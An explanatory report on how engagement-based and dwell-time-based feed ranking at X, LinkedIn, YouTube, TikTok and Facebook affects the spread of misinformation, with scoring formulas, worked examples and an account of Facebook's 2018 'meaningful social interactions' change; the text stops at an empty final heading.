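# Engagement-optimised and dwell-optimised feed ranking and the spread of misinformation

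## What is a ranking objective, and what are engagement, dwell time and misinformation?

A social media feed is a list of posts that software puts in order for one person at one moment. Few people reach the end, so the order largely determines what they see. Instagram users in 2016 missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to company figures that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). On large platforms, the software estimates how the viewer will respond to each post, combines those estimates into a single score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The ranking objective is the quantity that a platform builds this system to increase. It may be likes, replies and shares, the time people spend looking, or, as is now usual, a mixture.

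The choice of ranking objective matters for misinformation if false posts draw an unusual amount of one kind of response. A false headline that makes people angry enough to reply would rank high if the score counts replies, while one that people stop to look at without responding would rank high if the score counts seconds. Whether false posts draw these responses has to be measured, and researchers use several of the key terms in more than one sense.

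"Objective" can mean several things in feed ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which platform staff and academics wrote together after a workshop, distinguishes four levels. A company has overall goals, such as the number of people who visit each day. Its teams have goals for the next six to twelve months. Engineers use another set of measurements, taken over a week or two, to decide whether to launch a change. The fourth level is the quantities in the scoring formula itself, such as the predicted chance of a click. Below, "ranking objective" refers to the formula. A company can care about daily visits while its formula counts clicks, because a goal like "people come back next month" doesn't help the software choose the next post, whereas every post it shows produces an immediate record of what the viewer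 did.

### One feed request, from start to finish

When someone opens the app, the platform first gathers candidate posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, as updated in June 2026, Facebook collects recent posts from the person's friends, Pages and groups, leaving out those already flagged for breaking its rules, and then uses a lightweight model to narrow them to about 500. X draws on two pools, posts from accounts the viewer follows and posts by strangers, according to the description it published with its code in May 2026. To find the strangers' posts, its software represents users and posts as lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. X also removes duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from blocked accounts at this stage.

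The system next predicts how the viewer will respond to each post. Meta reports that Facebook has over 100 prediction models. Many predict actions, such as whether the viewer will comment on a post or share it. Others predict whether the viewer will stop or scroll past, and how long they will watch a video. Some predict how the viewer would answer a survey asking if the post was "worth your time". A prediction can be a probability or an amount. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single Instagram model that produces both kinds, including expected time spent, for a few hundred candidates per request.

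The platform then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get the weighted score. Real systems are more complicated; Instagram's also multiplies some groups of terms together. On X, actions that signal annoyance, such as blocking or reporting, carry negative weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, from deciding how much that reaction should count, which is a judgement by the platform.

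If a feed were sorted by score alone, someone who often replies to one friend would see that friend's posts over and over. Diversity rules limit this kind of repetition. X lowers the scores of repeated authors, and Facebook avoids running several videos in a row. Platforms also apply integrity demotions, which are rules outside the objective that lower posts judged false, harmful or low in quality without deleting them. Facebook's ranking system, for example, takes account of whether an independent fact-checking partner has rated a post false or partly false.

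Small demotions can have large effects, because people who miss a post can't pass it on. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute simulates a post spreading through a network. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The exact figures are specific to a toy model, but the jump shows why studies that attribute a feed's contents to its ranking objective should also consider demotions.

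The order of the stages varies by platform. Facebook applies some integrity processes while trimming the candidates, whereas X runs a last check for content such as spam and violence after it has picked the top posts. Facebook then adds recommended posts and, finally, advertisements. The recommended posts come from Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a separate ranking system with additional eligibility rules. Whatever the viewer does while scrolling becomes data for the next request.

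### Engagement and dwell time

From here on, engagement means a deliberate action on a post: a like, reply, share or click. Dwell time is how long a post stays on a person's screen. For video, it is usually called watch time.

Dwell time measures how long a post is on screen, which is only an indirect measure of a person's attention. In *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) studied dwell time using an imitation feed. When two posts were fully visible at once, the software could not detect which one the participant was reading, so the researchers counted the time for both. Pressing a button to like or share a post also adds to its dwell time, so they estimated how long each participant took to do this and subtracted it. Without this correction, a platform's dwell figures will partly reflect engagement.

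Dwell time is attractive to platforms because every recommended post produces one, even though nearly all posts produce no action. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Dwell time also covers people who rarely press anything. Meta gives the example of users who never press the "Like" button, for whom time spent reading may be a better clue to what they value.

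Much of the literature counts dwell as a form of engagement. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly include dwell time and watch time, alongside clicks and comments. X lists the probability of dwelling among its "engagement" predictions. Chen and colleagues call all of Instagram's predictions engagement predictions, including expected time spent. One of Facebook's models merges the two, predicting some combination of commenting, liking, sharing "and/or spending time viewing". A paper on "engagement-based ranking" may therefore be about a feed that rewards actions, time or both, and readers have to check the formula to find out which. Lin and colleagues separate the two, treating dwell as a first stage (trying a post) and engagement as a second (buying it). This report follows the same division and uses "engagement" in the narrower sense, which excludes dwell.

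### Misinformation, and two ways to count it

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person posting it intends to deceive. Someone who shares a fake cure in good faith is still spreading misinformation. To identify misinformation at scale, researchers either check the claims in posts or rate the sources.

The direct way to identify misinformation is for a fact-checker to read the post, look for evidence and give a verdict. This is slow and covers very little. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of 2,672 web domains that appear on lists of unreliable sites, found that only 67 of them (2.5%) had any claim in Google's database of published fact-checks. So even for publishers with bad reputations, the lack of a fact-check is almost no evidence that a story is true. Checkers also probably pick mostly claims that have already caught on, in which case a collection of checked claims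 will contain too many that spread well.

Rating sources takes less work than checking each post's claims. At the company NewsGuard, trained journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, and a researcher can then label any post that links to a rated site. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) uses common cut-offs, counting a site as low-credibility if it scores 30 or lower and as mainstream if it scores above 60. A low-credibility source is a publisher that experts or fact-checkers rate as unreliable. Li and Gao chose this method partly because a source's rating is already available when a new post enters the feed, before anyone has checked the post's claims. Different rating lists also agree fairly well. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) cites a correlation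 of 0.81 between NewsGuard and a rival, Media Bias/Fact Check.

Lists of unreliable sites can agree with each other and still share the same faults. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the word "misinformation" in research, points to two faults in defining it by links to such sites. The definition leaves out everything that isn't a link to one of them, and it counts everything they publish as untrue. The first fault is large in practice. On Bluesky, 8.7% of posts contained a link and NewsGuard's ratings covered 16% of those, so only about 1.4% of all posts had a label. The method also misses false claims written as plain text or spoken in a video, which makes it especially unsuitable for video apps. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which relies on NewsGuard scores, acknowledges the limitation and, more carefully than many papers, distinguishes "low-NG content" from misinformation.

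Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) estimates how much misinformation circulates on large platforms, and separately compares the influence of accounts that repeatedly misinform with that of credible sources. A platform could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Amplification needs a baseline

Amplification is how much more exposure some content, such as misinformation, gets under one feed ranking than under a stated baseline. Exposure means that the post appeared on a person's screen.

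The standard measure comes from Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. When Twitter began personalising its home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first). The researchers counted a tweet as seen once half of it had been visible for half a second, and compared that group with a sample of users on the ranked feed:

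$$\text{amplification} = \left(\frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts}}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who saw them}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

If 30 in 1,000 people see a set of posts in the ranked feed and 20 in 1,000 see it in the chronological feed, amplification is 50%. Zero means equal reach. In the 2020 data, every major party the researchers examined across seven countries had amplification above zero, so a positive figure is not very informative on its own. It is more informative to compare how much different kinds of content gain, but the result depends on how the content is labelled. When the researchers sorted news outlets by political bias, the partisan left's estimated gain differed noticeably between two published rating lists.

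Other audits use different baselines, so they measure different things. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares what left- or right-leaning test accounts on X see with what politically balanced test accounts see, so an account whose posts X promoted equally to everyone would score zero. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses the share of matching videos at the start of a session, before the feed has adapted to the viewer, as one baseline, so any kind of video that TikTok shows new users in large numbers counts as normal.

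The chronological feed remains the usual choice, but it isn't neutral, although people sometimes treat it that way. In the model of *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), each followed account takes up space in a chronological feed in proportion to how much it posts, which favours accounts that post constantly. The versions companies test are often not purely chronological; Cunningham and colleagues note that they typically keep some quality filters and diversity rules.

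In a 2020 experiment cited by Cunningham and colleagues, moving Facebook users to a chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content they saw by 70%. Equivalently, the share in the ranked feed was about 41% lower than in the chronological baseline, so by the usual measure Facebook's ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources. But the ranked feed used quality terms as well as engagement predictions. If the baseline had been the same ranking without the quality terms, the result might have been the opposite, and we can't tell from this experiment. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) conclude in *Making Amplification Measurable* that no single baseline is correct, and that a study should name the one it used and preferably try several.

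### What people see, share and believe

A ranking objective directly affects only exposure, meaning which posts people are shown. People then choose what to share, and each share makes the post a candidate for other people's feeds. Share counts therefore reflect both how widely the feed showed a post and how readily people shared it. A false post might get 1,000 shares because the feed showed it to a million people, or because 10,000 people saw it and were unusually likely to share it. Only the first case would point clearly to the ranking, which is why Stray and colleagues want amplification measured in views.

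Belief is a separate outcome from exposure and sharing. People share claims they doubt, to mock them or to ask if they are true, and they believe claims they never share. Lin and colleagues therefore asked raters two separate questions, "how likely would you be to share this?" and "how likely is this to be true?" Evidence that a ranking change alters exposure does not show that it changes what people think. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes seldom move attitudes, such as satisfaction, well-being and polarisation, enough for a typical experiment to detect. Belief in a particular false claim is narrower than these attitudes, and researchers have to ask people about it directly to measure it.

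## How do engagement and dwell scores rank the same posts differently?

A score built from predicted actions and one built from predicted viewing time will put some posts in opposite orders, because a person can look at a post for fifteen seconds without pressing anything, or like a friend's photo after half a second and scroll on. Which posts swap places depends on the formula and the weights, and X has published enough of both to calculate this.

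### The two formulas

An engagement score is a weighted sum of predicted actions. For a viewer $u$ and a post $i$, let $p_a(u,i)$ be the estimated probability that the viewer takes action $a$ on the post, and let $w_a$ be the weight the platform gives that action:

$$S_{\text{engagement}}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,p_a(u,i)$$

If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, a post with a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.07.

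A dwell score starts from $T$, the number of seconds the post will stay on the viewer's screen. The platform can use the expected number of seconds, or the probability that the viewer stays past some threshold $\tau$:

$$S_{\text{seconds}}(u,i)=E[T] \qquad\text{or}\qquad S_{\text{long dwell}}(u,i)=P(T>\tau)$$

These two versions can disagree with each other. Suppose every viewer spends 10 seconds on one post, while another post loses 19 viewers in 20 at once and holds the twentieth for 200 seconds. Expected dwell is 10 seconds for both. With a threshold of 15 seconds, though, the steady post scores zero and the divisive one scores 5%, and with a threshold of 8 seconds the steady post wins by 100% to 5%. The general relation is

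$$E[T]=\int_0^\infty P(T>t)\,dt$$

so a threshold uses one point on a curve and expected seconds uses the whole of it. That includes the far end of the curve, where someone has put the phone down with a post still on the screen.

A mixed score is the engagement sum plus one or both dwell terms, each with its own weight:

$$S_{\text{mixed}}=\sum_a w_a\,p_a+w_T\,E[T]+w_L\,P(T>\tau)$$

The weight $w_T$ is in points per second, whereas the other weights are in points per unit of probability. Even a very small $w_T$ can matter, because people spend several seconds on a post that they have a 1% chance of replying to.

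### Why engineers add dwell time

Viewers rarely act on posts, which makes actions hard to learn from. If viewers act on 1% of the posts they see, a thousand showings give the model about ten positive examples and 990 with the same negative label. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's previous ranking model trained on only a random tenth of the showings that got no click. Every showing produces a dwell time, which helps the model distinguish between posts that viewers didn't act on.

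LinkedIn's engineers added a dwell signal with silent readers in mind. *LiRank* (Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to capture "passive but positive engagement". Calling the engagement "positive" is an assumption, because someone who rereads a confusing sentence or stops to work out whether a photograph is fake also produces a long dwell, and the timer does not record the reason.

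Clicks are more common than replies, but they don't measure what the viewer does next. A headline that promises more than the article delivers still gets clicks. Platforms address this by combining clicks with time spent. Twitter's 2023 formula included a term for the chance that a viewer would open a post's conversation and stay for at least two minutes. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user called Mick on the code that X released after 24 November 2026, X's formula gives 0.274 points for a click and 0.385 for clicking in and staying at least ten seconds. LinkedIn has also used short dwell as a signal. *MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024) describes a system that predicts the chance of a "skip", defined as less than several seconds of viewing.

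### How LinkedIn turns seconds into a signal

For each member and candidate post, the 2024 LinkedIn system estimates the chances of a like, comment, share, vote, click and "long dwell", then calculates a weighted sum. One branch of the neural network predicts clicks and long dwell, and another predicts what LinkedIn calls contributions (likes, comments and shares).

Borisyuk and colleagues found dwell times too erratic to predict directly, even on a logarithmic scale. A fixed dwell-time threshold favoured content that takes longer to get through. For example, most videos but hardly any one-line job announcements can hold someone for 15 seconds. Thresholds that engineers set by hand also went out of date as members' habits changed.

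The engineers settled on a moving threshold. They group showings by position in the feed, type of content and platform, measure the spread of dwell times in each group every day, and count a dwell as long if it exceeds a chosen percentile of its group, such as the 90th. In an invented example, the 90th percentile might be 8 seconds for short text posts in tenth place and 40 seconds for videos in first place. Nine seconds on the text post would then count as a long dwell, but 35 seconds on the video would not. At the 90th percentile, one showing in ten counts as long in every group, so a post gains no advantage from a slow format or a high position in the feed. The model also gets about 100 positive examples per 1,000 showings, compared with 10 for an action with a 1% rate.

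This corrects for position and format only as finely as the groups distinguish them. Borisyuk and colleagues do not name length as a grouping feature. If a 30-word text post and a 300-word one are in the same group, the same threshold applies to both, and the longer one will pass it more often.

Lin and colleagues subtracted the time it takes to press a button, but neither LinkedIn paper mentions doing this. A member who types a comment usually keeps the post on screen while typing, so a single comment can count as both a contribution and a long dwell.

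In LinkedIn's tests on live traffic, adding the long-dwell model raised total time spent by 0.8%, time per post by 1% and the number of member sessions by 0.2%. LinkedIn has over a billion members, so even a 0.2% increase means a lot of extra visits.

LinkedIn's 2026 ranker still predicts the same two targets, long dwell and contribution, and combines the predictions using weights. The threshold for long dwell depends on the type of post. The model that makes the predictions has changed. It now takes in up to a thousand posts the member has seen, with the member's response to each, and scores around 500 candidate posts at once.

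Training this model exposed another bias in dwell time. If a member spent more than 15 seconds on the first post of a visit, they were more likely to spend more than 15 seconds on later posts too. Dwell time therefore partly measures how much of a hurry the person is in. In training, the model could use earlier dwells in a visit to predict later ones. It can't do this on the live site, where it has to score the whole batch before the member has looked at any of it. Hertel and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the order of posts within each visit in the training data. Hiding each visit's posts from one another also worked, but it slowed training.

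With the new ranker, members spent 2.10% more time and liked, commented or reshared 3.52% more often than with the old one, so better prediction can increase both. The two goals conflict when two posts compete for one slot and members would read one but comment on the other. Which post ranks higher then depends on the weights given to each goal, which neither LinkedIn paper reports.

### The weights at X

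Twitter (now X) published weights in 2023 and new ones in 2026. The 2023 figures below come from the list in Social Media Today. The August 2026 figures come from Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, and from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the released code.

| Prediction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
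| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | 10 | – |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Each second of dwell | – | 0.004 |
| Dwell, yes or no | – | 0 |

A dash means that these sources give no figure. The 2023 numbers had themselves moved: in the version that CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes, a reply was worth 27 reposts. (CSMaP is New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.)

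The weights mostly reflect how rare each action is, so a reply weight ten times the like weight doesn't mean the company values replies ten times as much. According to Twitter's documentation, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company first set the weights so that each action would contribute a "near-equal amount" to the average score, and later adjusted them "to optimize for platform metrics". If one viewer in five likes a post and one in 200 replies, a reply needs 40 times the weight of a like for the two actions to contribute equally. How far a weight departs from that level shows how much the platform favours the action, but outsiders would need the average probabilities to calculate this.

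The 2023 formula apparently had no term for dwelling on a post in the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* approved of the omission, arguing that such a term would amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". Experiments have since tested whether false posts are the ones people stare at. Twitter did count staying in a conversation for two minutes and watching half of a video, but the viewer had to open the conversation or play the video first.

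By early 2026 X had added two dwell terms to its feed scoring. *X Algorithm Playbook* reproduces the code, which has one term for whether the viewer will dwell and another for how long. The code X released in May 2026 again predicted both but left out the weights, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. X released the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release. The yes-or-no term had a weight of zero, so of the two dwell terms, only the predicted duration affected a post's score.

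Each second of expected dwell adds 0.004 points to a post's score, so 125 seconds add as much as one like. That ratio assumes the like is certain to happen, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating it as a real exchange rate. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.02 points, the same as five seconds of expected dwell.

X keeps changing these weights. According to Mick, by the end of November 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. The thread has no newer weight for a second of dwell, so the example below uses the August weights.

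### Three posts, three orders

Take three posts competing for one person's feed. Post A is an accurate news report. Post B has a startling false headline that people stop to look at. Post C makes a false claim that starts arguments. The predictions are invented:

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Quote | Expected seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate report | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 6 |
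| B, startling false headline | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 14 |
| C, false claim that provokes argument | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 9 |

For post C, the action terms are 0.5 × 0.03 for likes, 1 × 0.015 for reposts, 5 × 0.03 for replies and 5 × 0.004 for quotes, which add up to 0.200. Replies supply three quarters of that. Nine seconds of dwell at 0.004 add another 0.036. The same steps for the other two posts give:

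| Post | Actions alone | Points from dwell | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.084 |
| B | 0.0365 | 0.056 | 0.0925 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.036 | 0.236 |

Ranking by actions alone gives the order C, A, B, while ranking by dwell time alone gives B, C, A. The mixed score gives C, B, A. The accurate report (A) comes last despite having the highest chance of a like, because X's small dwell weight is enough to lift the false headline (B) above it.

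B trails A by 0.0235 on actions and leads it by 8 seconds, so B overtakes A once a second of dwell is worth more than 0.0235 ÷ 8, or about 0.0029 points. B trails C by 0.1635 and leads it by 5 seconds, so it needs about 0.033 points per second to reach the top. X's weight of 0.004 is between these two thresholds, close to the lower one. No dwell weight puts A above C, since C leads on both actions and seconds. If X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed nothing else, B would still beat A, but its lead would fall by about half, from 0.0085 to 0.0043.

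A long-dwell signal like LinkedIn's could give a different result for the same viewing times. If A were a short text post and B a video, A's 6 seconds might be unusually long for its type, while B's 14 seconds might be ordinary. A would then be more likely than B to pass its threshold. If both were text posts in the same group, B would probably keep its advantage.

The example also leaves out the negative terms, which are large. With the August weight of −43.2 for "not interested", C loses its lead over A if the viewer is 0.35 percentage points more likely to press that button on C than on A. B falls below A if the difference is just 0.02 percentage points, or one viewer in 5,000. A false post that annoys even a few people can therefore rank lower than its replies alone would place it, provided the model predicts the annoyance.

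X then adjusts the sum to get the final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author. If A came from a followed account and B from a stranger, B would fall to 0.069 and rank below A, while C from a stranger would still lead with 0.177. X also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, to 62.5% for the second post, 43.75% for the third and 34% for the fourth, with a floor of 25%. If an account posted four claims as provocative as C, the fourth would score 0.080, just below the accurate report.

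### Weights multiply predictions, not counts

X's formula scores a post using the estimated chance that a particular viewer will like or report it, so the same post has a different score for each viewer. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. After the August release, people on X divided the weight of a report, −234, by the weight of a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a long comment to the code explaining the mistake. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be huge for a small chance of one to noticeably affect the score.

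For the same reason, a like from one person does not add 0.5 to the score a post has for the next person. Counts can still matter indirectly, because the model may use them to make its predictions. They clearly matter at LinkedIn, where Hertel and colleagues removed about 80% of the features their old model used but found that they needed to keep a post's popularity, which improved a standard measure of the long-dwell predictions by 2.5%. A false post that gets many early reactions can therefore rank higher in later viewers' feeds, because those reactions can raise the model's predictions.

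The score is built from predictions, so it includes their errors, and the weights magnify them. If the model put C's chance of a reply at 3% when the truth was 2%, the mistake would add 0.05 to C's score, the same as 12.5 seconds of dwell. Platforms therefore try to calibrate their models so that events predicted to happen 1% of the time happen about 1% of the time. LinkedIn built a calibration step into its neural network in 2024, and its offline estimate of the contribution rate rose by 1.08%.

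### How people game each signal

Anyone who knows that replies score well can write posts to attract them, by asking a question everyone can answer, making an obvious mistake or insulting a large group of people. The reply term scores a thank-you and a furious correction the same way. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, has said that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. X responded with a bonus for replies to friends' posts. Bier called it a "15x boost" in the post that 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes. In the August code, the bonus adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, raising it to 20, or four times as much.

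The bonus narrows the gap in the example but doesn't close it. If A were an original post and the viewer and its author followed each other, its score would rise from 0.084 to 0.159. C, which comes from a stranger, would still score higher, at 0.177.

To target bait directly, X added labels on 19 November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. The labels were switched off at first. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies "are not counted" when the software ranks a post with that label. Code added later looks up the labels for the top 200 candidate posts in each feed. Mick thinks the rule is probably live but cannot confirm it, because the last switch is not in the public code.

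If the rule is active and C gets the reply label, C's score falls by 0.150 to 0.086 and the order becomes B, C, A. Removing the credit for argument puts B, the startling false headline, first because its score never depended on replies. A, the accurate report, is still last.

Posters can also increase viewing time by promising a result in a video's opening seconds and holding it back until the end, or by burying a post's one interesting fact under several paragraphs. Each extra second of expected dwell adds the same 0.004 points at X whether the viewer is absorbed or just waiting. Posters can exploit a different weakness with very short clips, because a viewer can get through most of a three-second video before deciding whether to watch it. X's code gives credit for a "quality view" only if a video exceeds a minimum length. Its score for finishing a video applies only to videos longer than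 30 seconds and, as of Mick's thread, has a weight of zero.

LinkedIn's moving threshold offers some protection against padding. If all video creators pad their videos, the 90th percentile for videos rises and nobody gains. But a creator who pads a video while others don't still does better, so the incentive remains.

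## What have the large platforms optimised, and what happened when Facebook switched?

A platform that dislikes what its score rewards can add a corrective rule, as X did with reply bait, or change the objective, as YouTube did. When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team was maximising video views, and Business Insider reports that machine learning soon greatly increased them. But viewers were often hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

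### Clicks, time and satisfaction

YouTube says it began ranking suggested videos by watch time in March 2012 and started adjusting search results the same way that October. It gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of what ranking by clicks had rewarded when it explained the change. YouTube expected watch time to bring creators more engaged audiences and its partners more revenue, and it took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found.

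YouTube counted what people watched after a suggested video as well as the video itself. A short video that led to an hour of watching could therefore rank above a long one that ended the visit. Some creators had been shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and YouTube told them this wouldn't help.

For about four years, YouTube mainly followed the idea that more watching means happier viewers. In 2016 the company changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", using viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019). By 2019 it was also working with two newer measures, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

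Facebook's feed ranking relied mainly on likes, comments and shares until 2015, when it added the time a person spends viewing a story. Yu and Tas, in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, explained that people often want to see news of a serious event without liking or commenting on it. Since someone may spend ten seconds on a story only because their connection is slow, Facebook looked for stories that a person viewed for much longer than most others in their feed. This corrects for slow readers and slow phones, but not for the length of a post.

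LinkedIn's engineers announced their dwell signal in 2020, again with silent readers in mind. They also reasoned that a member who opens an article and comes straight back has shown little interest in it.

TikTok is known as the watch-time app, and an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101" largely supports that reputation. Ben Smith described the document in the *New York Times* in December 2021 and reported that TikTok pursued growth in daily users through two measures, retention and time spent. But the simplified formula in the document combined predicted likes and comments with terms for playing a video and for expected playing time.

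Since buying X, Elon Musk has described its aim as maximising "unregretted" user time. In January 2025 he wrote that negative posts were increasing the total time people spent on X but not their unregretted time. Although this goal is about time, the formulas X has published since 2023 mostly reward engagement.

All of these feeds ended up mixing the two kinds of signal, most of them through many small changes that outsiders couldn't date. In January 2018, Facebook made a large, public shift away from time spent and towards comments and reshares, which is the closest thing to a full-scale test of the difference between the two kinds of signal.

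### What Facebook changed in January 2018

Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The software would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and show those higher in the feed. It would also favour posts by friends and family over public content, so publishers and businesses should expect less reach and video watch time. Facebook made these two changes together, which has complicated every later attempt to measure the effect of either one.

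Facebook publicly justified the change on grounds of well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and warned that time spent on the site would probably fall. Mosseri told CNN that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time and undervaluing interaction.

Facebook also had a commercial reason to switch. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, drew on internal documents collected by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never established why activity was falling, but suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out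 ordinary posts.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents, staff had little over a month to decide how many points each interaction should earn. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of response encouraged people to post again. The resulting scale for the first half of 2018 was:

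| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Other reports based on the documents give some different point values. Hagey and Horwitz list 30 points for some event replies, while CBS News lists 15 for both event replies and comments, which suggests that Facebook reserved the 30 points for longer comments.

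A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so "You people are all idiots" would have qualified. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying them by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A stranger's five-word insult was therefore worth 9 points. Twenty such insults would earn a post 180 points, the same as 180 likes without any reduction.

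MSI was first a team goal, which then shaped the scoring formula. Staff judged whether the feed was succeeding by the total points for interactions that had already happened. The ranking system predicted interactions and ordered posts to increase that total.

The survey didn't fully support the scoring scale. People cared more about who had responded than about how they had responded, and many didn't much value having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The scale still gave its top score to a reshare with a few words added.

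Facebook friends were not necessarily close. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a staff presentation from May 2018 in which an employee argued that ranking had removed almost all the downside of accepting friend requests, because the software could hide an acquaintance's dull posts, and that bad content can travel further through the resulting loose ties. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

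### What happened to time and engagement

At the end of January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that changes to Facebook had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day (quoted in Nieman Lab), or about 5% according to Fortune (2018). This drop dates from late 2017, before Facebook announced the new ranking, though people often connect it with MSI.

The evidence on what happened after the switch is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted, while the drop in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests from August 2018. According to an internal note from November 2019, described by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both could be right if people spent less time on Facebook overall but more of it in the feed. Moving the objective away from time did not clearly reduce the time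 people spent on the ranked posts.

The switch was also less complete than the announcement implied. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By September it had chosen 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" that combined MSI with recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits. A study that treats Facebook after January 2018 as one engagement-ranked feed therefore averages over several mixtures of ranking objectives.

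### False and angry posts

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. He said the ranking also favoured "fad/junky science", among other things, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Peretti had a stake in the matter because his company had lost traffic, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and cited it in a memo.

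A Facebook researcher checked the pattern that November. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this.

Political parties gave similar accounts. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change, and parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Facebook researchers also heard such complaints from Taiwan and India. The people complaining had something to gain by blaming Facebook, and their accounts concern hostility rather than misinformation, since a harsh attack on an opponent can be accurate.

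Facebook staff's most direct finding about falsehood was that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Cunningham and colleagues also cite an internal analysis from 2019, which found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under Facebook's own scoring system. Both findings explain how a score that rewards reshares and comments could favour false posts, but neither compares how much misinformation people saw before and after January 2018.

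Staff also found some benefits. Posts that reached users through people they knew well tended to be more reliable than posts from distant acquaintances, and users valued them more. But in surveys over the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

### Taking points away

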